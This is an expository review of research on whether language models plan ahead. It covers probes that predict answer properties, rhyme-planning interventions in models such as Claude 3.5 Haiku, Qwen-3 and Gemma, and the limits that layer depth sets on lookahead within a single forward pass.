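Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Response Planning in LLM*, tried to predict properties of a complete answer before the model had written any of it. They trained small neural-network probes on activations from the prompt to predict six properties:

- the length of the answer in tokens
- the number of reasoning steps in a maths solution
- which of four animals would appear in a story
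- which option the model would choose after explaining its reasoning
- whether its answer to a hard question would be correct
- whether its verdict on a factual claim would match the truth

The distance here is the length of the answer, or how far into it the property appears. In models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, predicted lengths and step counts correlated with the real ones, more strongly in models trained to follow instructions. For the other four properties, the probes did better than guessing. They also kept some accuracy on a second dataset for the same task, which suggests they had learned more than the quirks of one set of prompts. In each of the four model families compared for size, larger models gave better results.

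All this might be predictable from the prompt even if the models don't plan. Dong and colleagues had the models always write their most probable token, so the prompt completely determines the answer, and in principle one could calculate everything about the answer from it. A probe may do a rough version of that calculation using features such as the difficulty of a question or the kind of text it asks for.

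Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, found a case where this seems to happen. They predicted the length of a model's written reasoning from its first few tokens. The predictions were good for a task called Parity, in which the model decides whether a certain digit appears an odd or even number of times in a sequence. The model checks the digits one by one, so the length of its reasoning depends on the length of the sequence, which is plainly visible. The predictions were poor for a task called Cycle, in which the model follows links to find out whether two points are connected. The length of that reasoning depends on how far apart the points are, which is hard to see at a glance.

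Dong and colleagues argue that the information builds up over the layers, in a different way for each property, and so must come from learned computation instead of simple statistical correlation. This reasonably answers the objection that the probe merely picks up individual words. But the information could still be about the prompt, since a model also needs several layers to recognise that a maths problem is hard. The animal property is similar to the one in Hanna and Ameisen's story experiment, where a probe could predict the animal but replacing the activations it read rarely changed which animal appeared.

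Dong and colleagues also applied their probes at later points in the answer. Accuracy started high, fell in the middle and rose again near the end. They interpret this pattern as the model outlining its answer, concentrating on local wording for a while and then returning to the outline. Accuracy could also have dipped because they trained the probes on activations from the prompt, and activations in the middle of an answer may store the same information in a different form.

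### The next paragraph

In *ParaScopes*, Pochinkov, Volkova and colleagues (2025) tried to decode the text of the next paragraph from the activations of a 3-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2 at the preceding paragraph break. In one method, they copied the activations from every layer into an otherwise blank prompt and let the model generate text. In the other, they used a linear map to convert the activations into a vector that a separate program could turn into text.

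The similarity score compares summary vectors of the decoded and real paragraphs. The copying method averaged 0.43 and the linear map 0.55. The score was 0.20 with a blank prompt and no information, and 0.50 with the first five tokens of the real paragraph revealed. When the model rewrote the paragraph from the whole preceding text, the score was 0.82.

The information at the break is equivalent to about five tokens of the real paragraph. This figure is an amount of information, not a distance, because most of it concerns the subject, which applies to the whole paragraph. The linear map produced text in the same general area as the real paragraph 76% of the time, but matched it in moderate detail only 3% of the time. The copying method matched the general area less often (43%) and moderate detail more often (15%). When the researchers tried to decode an outline of a whole document from the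 end of the prompt, they got the general subject about half the time and little else.

Again, the subject of the next paragraph may simply be the subject of the document. To get around this, Pochinkov and colleagues had Gemma 2, a 9-billion-parameter model from Google, write about two unrelated topics in turn, such as blockchain and Mayan architecture, and decoded the tokens around the break. Averaged over 20 pairs of topics, similarity to the second topic was 0.12 before the break, 0.48 at the break and 0.65 after it. The activations change to reflect the second topic, but only when the model reaches the break, and the researchers call the model relatively myopic. However, the prompt specified both topics, so the model may not have needed to store the second one earlier.

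### Measuring shared information

All these results depend on how good the decoder is. Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Planning in Language Models*, wanted a measure that doesn't rely on a probe trained to predict a chosen fact. They collected the activations from every layer but the last while a model read the start of a text. They then measured how much these have in common with the last-layer activations at each later token, which determine what the model writes next.

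The activations contain too many numbers to compare directly, so the researchers first compressed them. They trained an encoder to assign each set of activations to one of a fixed list of codes, and a decoder to rebuild the activations from the code as accurately as possible. This forces activations with similar overall patterns to share a code. They used one encoder for the start of the text and another for the later states.

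The researchers then counted how often each pair of codes occurred together, and computed the mutual information

$$I(A;B) = \sum_{a,b} p(a,b)\,\log\frac{p(a,b)}{p(a)\,p(b)}.$$

Here $p(a,b)$ is the share of texts with early code $a$ and later code $b$, and $p(a)$ and $p(b)$ are the shares of each code alone. If the codes are unrelated, $p(a,b)$ equals $p(a)\,p(b)$, every logarithm is zero and so is the total. If there are two equally common codes and the later one always matches the earlier one, the total is $\log 2$, or one bit. Finally, they divided each value by the largest one found at any distance:

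$$\text{nMI}(\tau) = \frac{I(Z_{\text{start}};\,Z_{T+\tau})}{\max_n I(Z_{\text{start}};\,Z_{T+n})}.$$

$T$ is the length of the starting text and $\tau$ is the number of tokens after it. Each curve is scaled to peak at 1, so only its shape matters. A value of 0.2 in one task could represent more information than the peak in another.

Ustaomeroglu and colleagues trained small models on two artificial tasks. In the grammar task, the model continued a sequence according to the rules of an invented language. The shared information fell from its peak at the first token to about a fifth of that by $\tau = 10$. In the path-finding task, the prompt listed the links of a small network in random order, and the model had to write a route between two fixed points. The shared information stayed high along the route. In the shorter puzzles, with two steps to fill in, the early activations shared more information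 with the second step than with the first. The researchers compare this to a person solving the puzzle backwards from the goal.

The contrast may reflect the tasks as much as the models. The first few words of a sentence leave many continuations open, and early activations could hardly predict how each new word will narrow them. In the path puzzle, the prompt fixes the two correct routes. Measuring shared information avoids some problems with probes, but it can't distinguish a plan from any other connection between early and late activations. For example, Hanna and Ameisen's model that writes 0, 2, 4, 6 would score high at every distance. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues say they don't treat mutual information as a direct measure of planning.

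The path puzzles also contained a dead-end route that had no points in common with the two correct ones. In the shorter puzzles, the early activations of an ordinarily trained model shared 7.6 times as much information with the correct route it didn't write as with the dead end. In the longer puzzles, of which it solved only 60%, the ratio was 1.45. The model seems to recognise a second solution, much as Leela represented two lines of play, but this doesn't show that it compares the two solutions.

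### Eight tokens ahead in written reasoning

Xu and colleagues studied models that write out their reasoning before they answer. At each token of the reasoning, they used a probe to predict each of the next eight tokens from a single activation vector. The probe adds a learned vector for how many tokens ahead it is predicting, compresses the result to 256 numbers, expands it again and passes it to the model's own output layer. The researchers counted a prediction as correct if the real token was among the probe's top five guesses.

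Their main results come from a 7-billion-parameter model they trained on the same 12 tasks they tested. They expected its reasoning to be more regular than a general model's, and treated it as an upper limit. Accuracy was above 50% for the next two tokens and then generally declined up to the eighth. The decline was especially clear for knowledge questions, such as those in the exam-style benchmarks MMLU and GPQA. Qwen3-32B, a larger general-purpose model, scored much lower on every task.

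Later tokens remained fairly predictable only in Parity and Cycle. When solving these tasks, the trained model repeats the same phrases for each digit or link, so a probe that recognises the current place in the pattern can predict much of what follows. In Qwen3-32B, accuracy on these structured tasks dropped sharply.

The wording of the reasoning on Parity could be read several tokens ahead, but the answer could not be read until the model had finished counting. The researchers trained another probe to predict "odd" or "even" from each point in the reasoning, where guessing would be right half the time. The probe gave the correct answer a probability of 0.49, 0.51 and 0.51 after the fourth-last, third-last and second-last digits, and 0.97 after the last digit.

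On some knowledge questions, the probe could partly read the answer from the first few tokens. But its early guesses were less accurate than the answers the model gave when it had to reply without reasoning. Xu and colleagues conclude that the model has a rough impression of the answer at this stage but no precise plan for reaching it. This makes their results easier to reconcile with those of Dong and colleagues, since a model can have a rough idea of its answer long before it has worked out the words.

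### Readable and used

Lookahead requires information about future tokens to affect the present choice, and none of these curves shows that. Most of the studies only read activations. The transplants by Pal and colleagues and by Pochinkov and colleagues did change the output, but in a different text. They show that GPT-J can continue with "York" when it receives the right vector, not that "York" influenced its choice of "New" in the original sentence.

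Suppose a model is writing "The capital of Texas is Austin". If a probe can read "Austin" before the model writes "is", this adds to the measured distance, even though "Austin" has no influence on "is". Nainani and colleagues label a feature as improvisation if it encodes a later token but only affects the output immediately before that token. Such a feature can be active and readable for many tokens before it affects the output.

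The curves can also miss information that the model uses. A probe on one vector can't detect what the model stores at other positions, and a linear map may fail to read information that later layers can. The model may therefore still use information about text eight tokens ahead even if the score at that distance is low. To test that, researchers have to change the model's representation of a future word and see whether the words before it change too. They usually do this with rhyming verse.

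## Whether language models choose a rhyme before writing the line

Rhyming verse is a good test of lookahead because the first line fixes the sound that the second must end on but leaves the words before it open. Much of the research goes back to one couplet. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model Anthropic released in 2024, wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". It could have improvised, writing one sensible word after another and looking for a rhyme only when it reached the end. Or it could have planned, choosing "rabbit" before it wrote "His" and then choosing "starving" to lead up to it. Only planning involves lookahead, and the finished line doesn't show which happened.

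### The rabbit in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, concluded that Haiku had planned its rhyme. They used a transcoder with 30 million features and traced which of them contributed to the rhyme. According to Jacopin's summary, features for "rabbit" and "habit" were both active at the newline, the token that ends the first line, before Haiku had written any of the second line.

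When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the "rabbit" features, Haiku wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit". The two versions first differ at the fourth word, where "a" replaces "like", so the coming rhyme had influenced a word three places before it. In another test, they suppressed the features for both candidate rhymes and injected a feature for "green" taken from a different poem. They did this at one position in the prompt at a time, and it affected the last word only at the newline.

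Across 25 randomly chosen poems, injecting a word made Haiku end its line with that word 70% of the time, with a margin of error of nearly 20 points either way because the sample was so small. Lindsey and colleagues found features for a planned word in only about half of the poems, either because the transcoder missed some or because Haiku doesn't always plan.

The suppression result is stronger evidence that Haiku normally chooses a rhyme word at the newline, because the test removed something Haiku had computed itself. Injecting "green" shows that Haiku can write towards a word that researchers place there. Outside researchers can't rerun either test because Anthropic keeps the model and the transcoder private, so they have looked for the same behaviour in open models.

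### A noun that decides its article

Choosing between "a" and "an" requires planning one word ahead. Hanna and Ameisen gave five Qwen-3 models, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, 458 descriptions to complete, such as "Someone who handles financial records is". All five wrote "a" in more than 80% of the cases that needed it. The two smallest never wrote "an", the middle two sometimes did, and only the largest got more than 80% of the "an" cases right.

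The smaller models might not know the noun, so Hanna and Ameisen also tested them with arithmetic. After "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there", a model should write "is", because the answer is 1. Small models wrote "are" and then gave the right number, producing sentences like "there are 1 dog". They could work out the answer but didn't use it when choosing the verb.

Hanna and Ameisen switched off the features for the upcoming noun in cases where a model had correctly written "an", and "an" became less likely. Boosting those features where a model had failed to write "an" made it much more likely. The boost also worked in the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, which usually failed without it. Results hardly changed in cases that called for "a". Since "a" is far more common, a model can write it by default and needs the noun only when the default is wrong.

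Hanna and Ameisen tested whether the "accountant" feature raises the score of "an" directly, because the vector it adds happens to point partly in the direction that does so at the output. If so, the model would need no mechanism for fitting articles to nouns, just a general tendency to write some article here. They repeated the interventions with every other feature frozen, so that a change in the noun's features could reach the output only directly. The effects became much weaker, and boosting the noun's features did harm as often as good. Most of the influence therefore passes through other features, such as one that promotes "an".

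One could still object that the model treats "an accountant" as a single unit, like a long word, and so doesn't need to plan to start it correctly. Hanna and Ameisen reply that "is 1 dog left" is much less likely to be a single unit, and that the verb results look similar.

The ability doesn't carry over well to other kinds of agreement. In Spanish, where the article has to match the noun's gender, no model got more than 60% of the feminine articles right. The interventions also had little effect, mainly because few features for the coming noun were active. Chinese puts a measure word before many nouns, like "loaf" in "a loaf of bread". In a test on ten Chinese sentences, replacing one noun's features with another's produced the expected measure word at most 52% of the time. Hanna and Ameisen conclude that models learn to plan separately for each kind of problem.

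In all these cases, the planned word comes immediately or almost immediately after the word it influences, whereas the carrot couplet requires a model to plan over a whole line.

### How Qwen-3 finds its rhymes

Hanna and Ameisen next generated 985 first lines on 43 topics and had the models write a second line for each. The model with 14 billion parameters rhymed about 60% of the time, or 80% if matching vowels counted as a rhyme. In one couplet, the first line ended in "stayed" and the model wrote "Hope flickers where the shadows laid".

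The features involved suggest that the model worked out the rhyme mostly near the end of the second line, with little sign of planning at the start. Features that detect an approaching line ending then became active and led the model to attend back to the end of the first line and pick up the sound "-ayed", which raised the score of words like "laid".

Two interventions support this account. Strengthening the line-ending features near the beginning of the second line made most models rhyme more than two tokens early, and sometimes repeatedly, as in "Beneath the gray lay stray". Weakening these features cut the rhyming rate to under 20% in all but the smallest model, on couplets that the models had previously rhymed every time.

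But the model might also use the rhyme earlier in the line. To test this, Hanna and Ameisen intervened at the end of the first line, suppressing the features for the original sound and strengthening those for a sound from another couplet. The larger models then ended the second line on the new sound about 40% of the time. They rhyme only about 60% of the time without intervention, so the effect is substantial, and it meets the condition for forward planning.

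The words before the rhyme changed too, and in the two largest models they changed more than random sampling alone would explain. To count as backward planning, the new words would also have to suit the new rhyme, because strongly changing the activations could alter a line in many ways.

### Finishing the line with the steering switched off

A couplet from Maar and colleagues shows how to check whether a language model chooses a rhyme before writing the line. The first line ends in "brick", and Gemma 2 9B continued with "And stood for years, enduring every trick". When they steered the model towards rhymes in "-ain", its preferred ending became "sun and rain".

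To test whether steering changed more than the last word, we can remove that word from the steered line and turn the steering off. The model then continues from the "brick" line followed by "And stood for years, enduring sun and". If the steered model chose "sun and" to make way for "rain", the unsteered model should be less likely to finish with a rhyme for "brick". If the steering had changed only the last word, the line would still read "enduring every", and "trick" would fit as well as before. The drop in rhymes with "brick" therefore measures how much the earlier words were shaped for the new rhyme.

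When Hanna and Ameisen did this with their Qwen-3 couplets, the models returned to the original rhyme in nearly 60% of cases, compared with almost 100% for lines written without steering. However, the test used only couplets that had rhymed, so in the unsteered case the model was completing the same words it had already completed with a rhyme. The 60% is also about as often as the largest model rhymes under normal conditions. The steered lines therefore don't seem to have hindered the original rhyme much.

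They also repeated the test with the steering left on, and the model reached the new rhyme about equally often from the steered line and the original one. The steering may have been strong enough to hide a small difference between the lines. The largest models did reach the new rhyme slightly more often from the steered line, as planning would predict.

Maar and colleagues used a different version of the test and reached a more positive conclusion. They also removed the first line, leaving the model only the unfinished second line. In all 23 models they tested, the regenerated word belonged to the intended rhyme family more often than chance, and lines written under steering did nearly as well as normal ones.

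This test is easier to pass because a model can succeed by adapting only the last few words. For example, "Enduring sun and" leads to "rain" whatever the rest of the line contains. The couplet's subject could also help, since a poem about the weather may well end in "rain" even without a request for a rhyme. Steering reduces this second problem because the first line then belongs to a different rhyme family. It may not remove the problem completely, because Maar and colleagues calculated their steering directions from whole lines of verse, which have subjects as well as sounds.

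Together, the two sets of results suggest that the models prepare for the rhyme, but mostly over the last few words. Hanna and Ameisen found more direct signs of this preparation. In a minority of couplets, the largest Qwen-3 model had an active feature for a particular word, such as "night", before it wrote "in the night". They also strengthened features of this kind while the model continued sentences from children's stories. In one continuation, a girl saw a cat and started to follow it. With the "night" feature strengthened, the model instead wrote "She saw a cat in the night". Strengthening a "dream" feature often produced "recurring dream". But even in the largest model, only 10% of the outputs contained the feature's word, made sense and had the wording before that word adapted to fit it.

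Maar and colleagues found a mechanism in Gemma 2 9B that also acts late. Two attention heads attend to the end of the first line throughout the second line, but they usually affect word choice only near the end of the second line. In four couplets, copying the output of these two heads from a steered run into an unsteered one reproduced 59% to 93% of the steering's effect on which continuation the model preferred.

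### What the newline holds

In Haiku, steering worked only at the newline, and much of the later debate is about whether other models use that token too. The newline has no sound of its own, so if it carries information about the rhyme, earlier layers must have moved that information there. By contrast, a model that has just read "brick" must represent "brick" at that word's position. Changing the activations there is similar to changing the word in the prompt, so we would expect the next line to change.

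The information at the newline may still not be about the future. It could be a record that the last line ended in "-ick", which the model has already read. Haiku's features for "rabbit" and "habit" are better evidence of a plan because neither word was in the prompt.

Maar and colleagues steered with averages. To turn an "-ick" rhyme into an "-ain" rhyme, they took 85 first lines of each kind, averaged the activations at one token, and added a multiple of the difference:

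$$h' = h + 1.5\,\bigl(\bar h_{\text{-ain}} - \bar h_{\text{-ick}}\bigr).$$

They applied this to models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. It changed the rhyme in all of them when applied at the last word of the first line, but had a strong effect at the newline only in Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B. In those two models the regeneration test gave similar results for both positions, so applying it at the newline altered the wording of the next line as well as its last word.

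*Where's the Plan?* used activation patching on 14 models with up to 70 billion parameters. The prompts came in pairs that differed in the last word of the first line, such as "fright" and "fear". The researchers copied the activations at one token, in every layer, from one prompt into the other, and counted how often the new line took the other prompt's rhyme:

| Model | Patched at the last word | Patched at the newline |
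|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 85% | 67% |

A linear probe could still predict the rhyme word from the newline in the largest model of each family. So in Llama 3.1 70B, information about the rhyme can be read at the newline, even though replacing all the activations there does not change the rhyme.

In Gemma 3 27B, information about the rhyme moves from the rhyme word at the end of a line to the newline that follows it. Patching the rhyme word changed the rhyme in the early layers but stopped working around layer 30. Patching the newline began to work at about the same depth and succeeded 63% of the time at layer 33. Five attention heads in layers 28 and 30 move most of this information. Patching in only the part of their output that came from the rhyme word changed the rhyme 57% of the time, while patching equally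 large random sets of heads, or any single head, had no effect. These results come from only five pairs of prompts, so the 63% figure could be anywhere between 48% and 78%.

These experiments measured only whether the last word rhymed, not whether the words before it had adapted to fit it. In the paper's printed examples, the prompt supplies the first three words of the second line. The experiments show where in Gemma 3 27B the information that decides the rhyme is located, but the evidence that this information also shapes the rest of the line comes from Maar and colleagues.

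### Steering the newline in small models

Jacopin tried to reproduce the Haiku result as closely as open tools allow. He tested seven pairings of four models, with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters, and publicly available transcoders. In each pairing, he suppressed the features for a poem's natural rhyme, injected a feature for a different word, and moved this intervention along the prompt one token at a time.

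As in Haiku, injecting a word had an effect at only one position in each pairing. But that position was the last token of the prompt in six pairings and the second-to-last in the seventh, never a newline. Even there, the injected word's probability rose above 1% in only two pairings, reaching 48% and 85%.

The prompts for this test stopped just before the rhyme word, so the model had no line left to plan. Jacopin therefore ran a second test in which the prompt ended at a newline and the model wrote the whole next line. This test used four pairings and produced 8,640 lines, including unsteered lines for comparison. In one pairing, the injected word "around" became the first word of the line in 703 of 720 cases, but the rhyme didn't change. A typical result was "Around the beach he soon found out", which still ends on the rhyme the poem called for.

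When Jacopin excluded every line containing the injected word, the number of lines in the new rhyme family fell from 17 without steering to 0 with it. With those lines included, the count rose from 21 to 38 out of 720, but a line that begins with an injected word such as "around" can also end with it and so be counted as a redirected rhyme.

Jacopin acknowledges that his test could have missed a feature meaning "end the line with this word". Lindsey and colleagues started from a finished rhyme and traced which features had led to it. Jacopin had no equivalent tool for these transcoders, so he searched for features whose output vector points towards a rhyming word. Such features tend to mean "write this word now", and when he used them at the newline, they made the model write the word immediately.

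His last experiment avoids the problem by not using features. He took pairs of poems that were identical except for the word at the end of the third line, which set a different rhyme for the fourth. He replaced the activations at the newline after that word, in every layer, with those from the other poem. If the newline held a plan for the rhyme in any form, the patch should have transferred it.

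With the patch, the fourth line took the other poem's rhyme in 11 of 1,260 cases, compared with 4 without it. This difference could easily be chance. The model kept its own rhyme in 384 cases with the patch and 357 without. Because the model rhymes correctly in fewer than a third of its lines, a perfect transfer of the plan would have produced perhaps 360 lines with the new rhyme, far more than the 11 observed.

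This is strong evidence that the newline doesn't determine the rhyme in Gemma 2 2B. Llama 3.2 1B rhymed too rarely on these poems for the test to work, and Jacopin says that nothing about Haiku can be concluded from his results. The results also don't rule out planning at a position other than the newline, since the model can still attend directly to the last word of the previous line.

### The same model on verse and code

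Nainani and colleagues gave the carrot couplet to instruction-tuned Gemma 2 2B, which wrote "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit". No feature met their strict conditions for planning, which require that suppressing a feature also changes the words leading up to the rhyme. The features that led to "habit" included some for its sounds and others for compulsion, as in "had to grab". Features for "habit" itself had an effect only when the model was about to write that word, so Nainani and colleagues concluded that Gemma had improvised.

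The same procedure, run on 60 short Python tasks that the model could solve, classified 13 as planned and 11 as improvised, and left the rest unclassified. In one of the planned tasks, the model has to sort a list of marks by the second value in each entry. When it writes the comma after the list's name, a feature for "1" is already active, eight tokens before the "1" that selects the second value. Suppressing the feature made the model close the bracket instead of writing the comma, and the program failed. This looks like real lookahead, because the comma only makes sense if the sorting instruction follows.

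Another of their examples is harder to believe. The task is to compute a tetrahedral number, and the correct formula contains the factor $(n+2)$. Nainani and colleagues traced the plan for this "2" back to the word "find", about 18 tokens into the prompt. But the prompt says what to find only after that word, and activations at one token in such a model can't depend on later tokens, so the model can't have been planning the tetrahedral formula at "find". The example still met all the conditions because suppressing the feature changed the program and removed the "2", probably by damaging the model's reading of the task. Some of the other 12 planned tasks may have the same problem, so 13 out of 60 is best treated as an upper estimate of how many real cases of planning this procedure found.

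### Scale, tools and tasks

Laid side by side, the six studies of rhyme don't contradict one another as much as their conclusions suggest:

| Study | Models | Intervention | Effect on the rhyme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lindsey and colleagues | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Suppressing and injecting word features | The newline controls the rhyme, and the wording adapts |
| Hanna and Ameisen | Qwen-3, 0.6B to 14B | Exchanging sound features at the end of the first line | The larger models change the rhyme, but the wording rarely adapts |
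| Maar and colleagues | 23 models, 1B to 32B | Adding an average difference at one token | The last word works in all models, the newline strongly in two |
| *Where's the Plan?* | 14 models, 0.6B to 70B | Patching one token | The last word works in most models, the newline in one |
| Nainani and colleagues | Gemma 2 2B | Suppressing groups of features | No sign of planning in the carrot couplet |
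| Jacopin | Four models, 0.6B to 2.6B | Steering with features, and patching in one model | The newline has no clear effect |

Part of the remaining conflict comes from the groups' different definitions of planning. Maar and colleagues say planning starts at 1 billion parameters, while Nainani and colleagues find none when a 2-billion-parameter model writes a rhyme. A small model that stores the rhyme's sound but picks a matching word only at the last moment could pass Maar and colleagues' test and fail Nainani and colleagues'.

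Size matters a great deal for articles, which larger Qwen-3 models handle steadily better. It also matters for rhyme, at least up to a point, since the smallest models barely rhyme. But size alone doesn't explain which models use the newline. Gemma 2 9B uses it, while Llama 3.1 70B, nearly eight times as large, does not. In Gemma 3, the effect is absent at 12 billion parameters and strong at 27 billion, which suggests that size and some feature of Gemma's design or training both play a part. *Where's the Plan?* does not identify what that feature might be.

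Whether a model stores the rhyme at the newline may also matter less than the debate implies. Attention reaches any earlier token, so Llama 3.1 70B can get the sound from the last word before the newline whenever it needs it. Where a model stores the rhyme is a separate question from how early it starts writing towards it, and a model could plan a whole line without storing anything at the newline.

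The choice of tools also affects the results, but less on this point. *Where's the Plan?* used the steering method of Maar and colleagues to repeat its comparison of the three largest models, and found the same pattern as with patching. Jacopin's patching result agrees with his feature results and with the zeros for the smaller Gemma 3 models. The tools matter more for detecting plans for specific words. Nobody has applied a transcoder as large as Anthropic's to these open models, and Hanna and Ameisen say their rule for finding sound features misses many of them. If some features for the old rhyme stayed active during steering, the model would have been pulled towards two rhymes at once, and its wording would have adapted less to the new one.

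The carrot couplet may encourage planning. Very few words rhyme with "grab it", whereas dozens rhyme with "stayed". A model that reaches the end of the line without preparing for "rabbit" or "habit" may not be able to rhyme with "grab it", but it can choose a rhyme for "stayed" later. Similarly, but on a smaller scale, Hanna and Ameisen found that their features for particular words often appeared where the rhyme needed some preparation, as in "in the night". But Gemma 2 2B improvised the same carrot couplet, so a difficult rhyme doesn't make every model plan.

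Hanna and Ameisen also suggest why planning appears for articles before it appears for couplets. A model constantly has to choose between "a" and "an", so learning to choose well noticeably lowers its training loss, while couplets are rare. Ordinary training also puts little pressure on models to plan, because each prediction follows the real text and not the model's own output. If a model wrongly predicts "a", the text supplies "an" and the next prediction starts from there. In reinforcement learning, a model has to continue from its own mistakes, which Hanna and Ameisen expect to reward planning more.

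There is some evidence that instruction tuning improves planning. Instruction-tuned models generally scored higher than their base versions on Maar and colleagues' planning measures. Nainani and colleagues selected Python tasks that the instruction-tuned version of Gemma 2 2B could solve. The base version solved all 11 of the improvised tasks but only 7 of the 13 planned ones, though this selection favours the tuned version. In Qwen-3, the base models were slightly better at choosing articles, but the instruction-tuned ones were much better at choosing "is" or "are" after a sum. Hanna and Ameisen attribute this advantage to the maths in instruction tuning, which would mean that the models had practised that particular task and had not become better planners in general.

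## How layers, repeated computation and written reasoning limit or extend lookahead

A language model choosing between "a" and "an" must work out the coming noun within a single forward pass. A pass has a fixed number of layers, but how far networks look ahead per layer varies widely. Some small networks look more than three steps ahead per layer, while far larger ones look only a few steps ahead in total. A model that writes down its reasoning can follow a much longer plan than any it computes in one pass.

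### Counting the steps in one pass

Each layer of a transformer takes the output of the layer below as its input, so the layers run in order. Within a layer, the network can process all positions at the same time, so a longer text adds parallel computation but hardly any sequential steps. When attention carries information to a later token, that information also moves to a higher layer. To get a result from the top layer back to the bottom, the model has to write a token and run again.

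Layers are a rough measure of sequential computation, because some designs do much more within a layer than others. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, instead break the calculation into operations on at most two numbers and count the longest chain of sequential steps. For example, a network might have one input, two hidden layers of four units each, and one output. The first hidden layer multiplies the input by its parameters and replaces negative results with zero, which takes 2 steps. In the second, each unit multiplies four numbers by its parameters, adds the results, and replaces a negative sum with zero. The addition takes 2 steps, because the network can add two pairs at once and then add the two sums, so this layer takes 4. The output takes 3 more, for a total of 9.

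By this count, a pass through Google's open model Gemma 3 27B takes at most 11,662 steps on the longest text it accepts. For the 1B version, the limit is $4370 + 8\log_2 T$, where $T$ is the number of tokens, so doubling the length of the text adds only 8 steps. Most of the steps go into adding up long lists of numbers, so these counts don't mean that the models look thousands of moves ahead. How far ahead a network can look in one pass depends on the algorithm it has learned.

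### Climbing a tree from the goal

In *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer*, Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues (2024) worked out almost completely how a transformer with six layers and 1.2 million parameters, trained to find paths in random trees of 16 nodes, does so. The prompt lists the tree's edges and names the root and a goal leaf, and the network writes the path from root to goal one node at a time. At a fork, only the edges further down show which branch is right. The network found the whole path in 99.7% of 15,000 new trees.

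Suppose the path runs from the root through A, B and C to the goal G. The first layer copies the start of each edge to the position of its end, so the token for G in the list of edges also carries the information that C leads to it. A probe for the complete edge had an F1 of 0.11 at these positions before this layer and 1.00 after it. The first layer also copies the goal to the last position, where the network outputs its move. In the second layer, an attention head at that position attends to the edge that ends in G and copies its start, C. The third layer finds B in the same way, and the fourth finds A, which is the correct move from the root. With six layers, the network can trace back at most five edges.

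The researchers tested this account by replacing a head's output with the same head's output on a different tree that had the same node at that height above the goal. If the head only passes on that node, the swap should not affect the network's performance. For paths of up to five edges, the network kept close to 100% of its performance.

For longer paths in the trees, the network climbs from several places at once. It copies other nodes into tokens it no longer needs, such as commas, and uses these as working memory. If the last position holds the segment from B through C to G, and a comma holds the segment from A through E to B, the network can join the two at B and climb two more edges in one step. When Brinkmann and colleagues overwrote these extra positions after the fourth layer, it made no difference for goals up to four edges away and little for five, but a large difference beyond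 that.

If this isn't enough, the last two layers fall back on a guess that favours children that aren't leaves. The analysis covers only prompts that list the edges from the leaves upwards, and the researchers expect small variations for other orders.

### How joining segments doubles the reach

Climbing adds one edge per layer, whereas joining can double the length of what the network already has. Suppose that after the first layer every position holds a segment of one edge. If each later layer joins every segment to another of equal length that begins where it ends, the segments grow to 2, 4 and 8 edges, and after $\ell$ layers the reach is

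$$r_\ell = 2^{\ell-1}.$$

Ma and Sojoudi (2026) prove in *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* that a transformer with $k \ge 3$ layers can use this principle to look $1+2^{k-3}$ steps ahead. Their figure is lower because some layers are used for other tasks, such as collecting each node's neighbours.

| Layers | Climbing one edge at a time | Ideal doubling | Proved construction |
|---|---|---|---|
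| 3 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| 4 | 3 | 8 | 3 |
| 6 | 5 | 32 | 9 |
| 12 | 11 | 2,048 | 513 |

The proof shows that suitable parameters exist, but not that training a deep network would find them. *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* (2024) provides some evidence on this from small six-layer transformers, trained on graphs that required searching a set number of steps before choosing correctly. When the training examples were spread evenly over distances up to 20 steps, the network learned to solve nearly all of them. It did so by storing, for each node, the set of nodes reachable from that node, and merging these sets layer by layer.

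However, the network often merged smaller sets than it could have. A network trained on distances up to 12 steps also handled 13 and 14 but nothing longer, although six layers could reach 32 steps with ideal doubling. Training failed more often as the graphs grew, and making the network bigger didn't help.

Doubling also requires a problem that can be split into parts. If B can be reached from A and C from B, then C can be reached from A, and the network can work out either part first. In Sokoban, though, every push changes the board, so two routes that each work alone may block each other. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point to planning when actions have uncertain results. Under widely believed conjectures in complexity theory, no shallow circuit of reasonable size can solve that problem in general, so a network would struggle to do much of this planning in one pass.

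### What language models manage without writing

In *The Depth Ceiling*, Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026) tested how far language models can plan before they write anything. They used star-shaped graphs, in which several branches of equal length run out from a centre. The model is told which tip is the target and must name the first node on the way to it. All the branches look alike near the centre, so the model must trace the target's whole branch. The researchers counted a branch length as within a model's reach if the model did measurably better than guessing for at least one number of branches, which is a generous standard.

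| Model and test | Longest branch within reach, in steps |
|---|---|
| Eight-layer transformer, trained from scratch | 3 |
| Qwen 2.5-7B, fine-tuned | 3 |
| Qwen3-32B and GPT-4o, fine-tuned | 5 |
| GPT-5.4, given examples in the prompt, reasoning switched off | 7 |
| Best fine-tuned models, on branches longer than those in their training | 8 |
| Models trained to write out the steps | 20, the longest tested |

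The number of layers doesn't directly set these limits. The eight-layer network could climb seven edges using the method Brinkmann and colleagues found, but it learned to handle only three, and adding layers didn't raise the limit. Each model trained on branches of a single length and was scored only on its final answer, so it couldn't learn the method on short branches first. The small networks in *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* trained on short and long problems together and got much further. GPT-5.4's seven steps are therefore best read as what it has learned to do on this puzzle, and its architecture may allow more.

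The mistakes suggest that the models also work backwards from the target. When Qwen 2.5-7B failed, 95% of its wrong answers named a node further along the correct branch, as one would expect if it had started at the target and stopped too early. Training on written steps can also extend how far a model looks ahead within a single forward pass. Xu, Jettkant and Ruis taught the small transformer to write out the steps, then gradually removed them from its training. With two branches, it eventually solved paths of up to six steps perfectly without writing the steps out.

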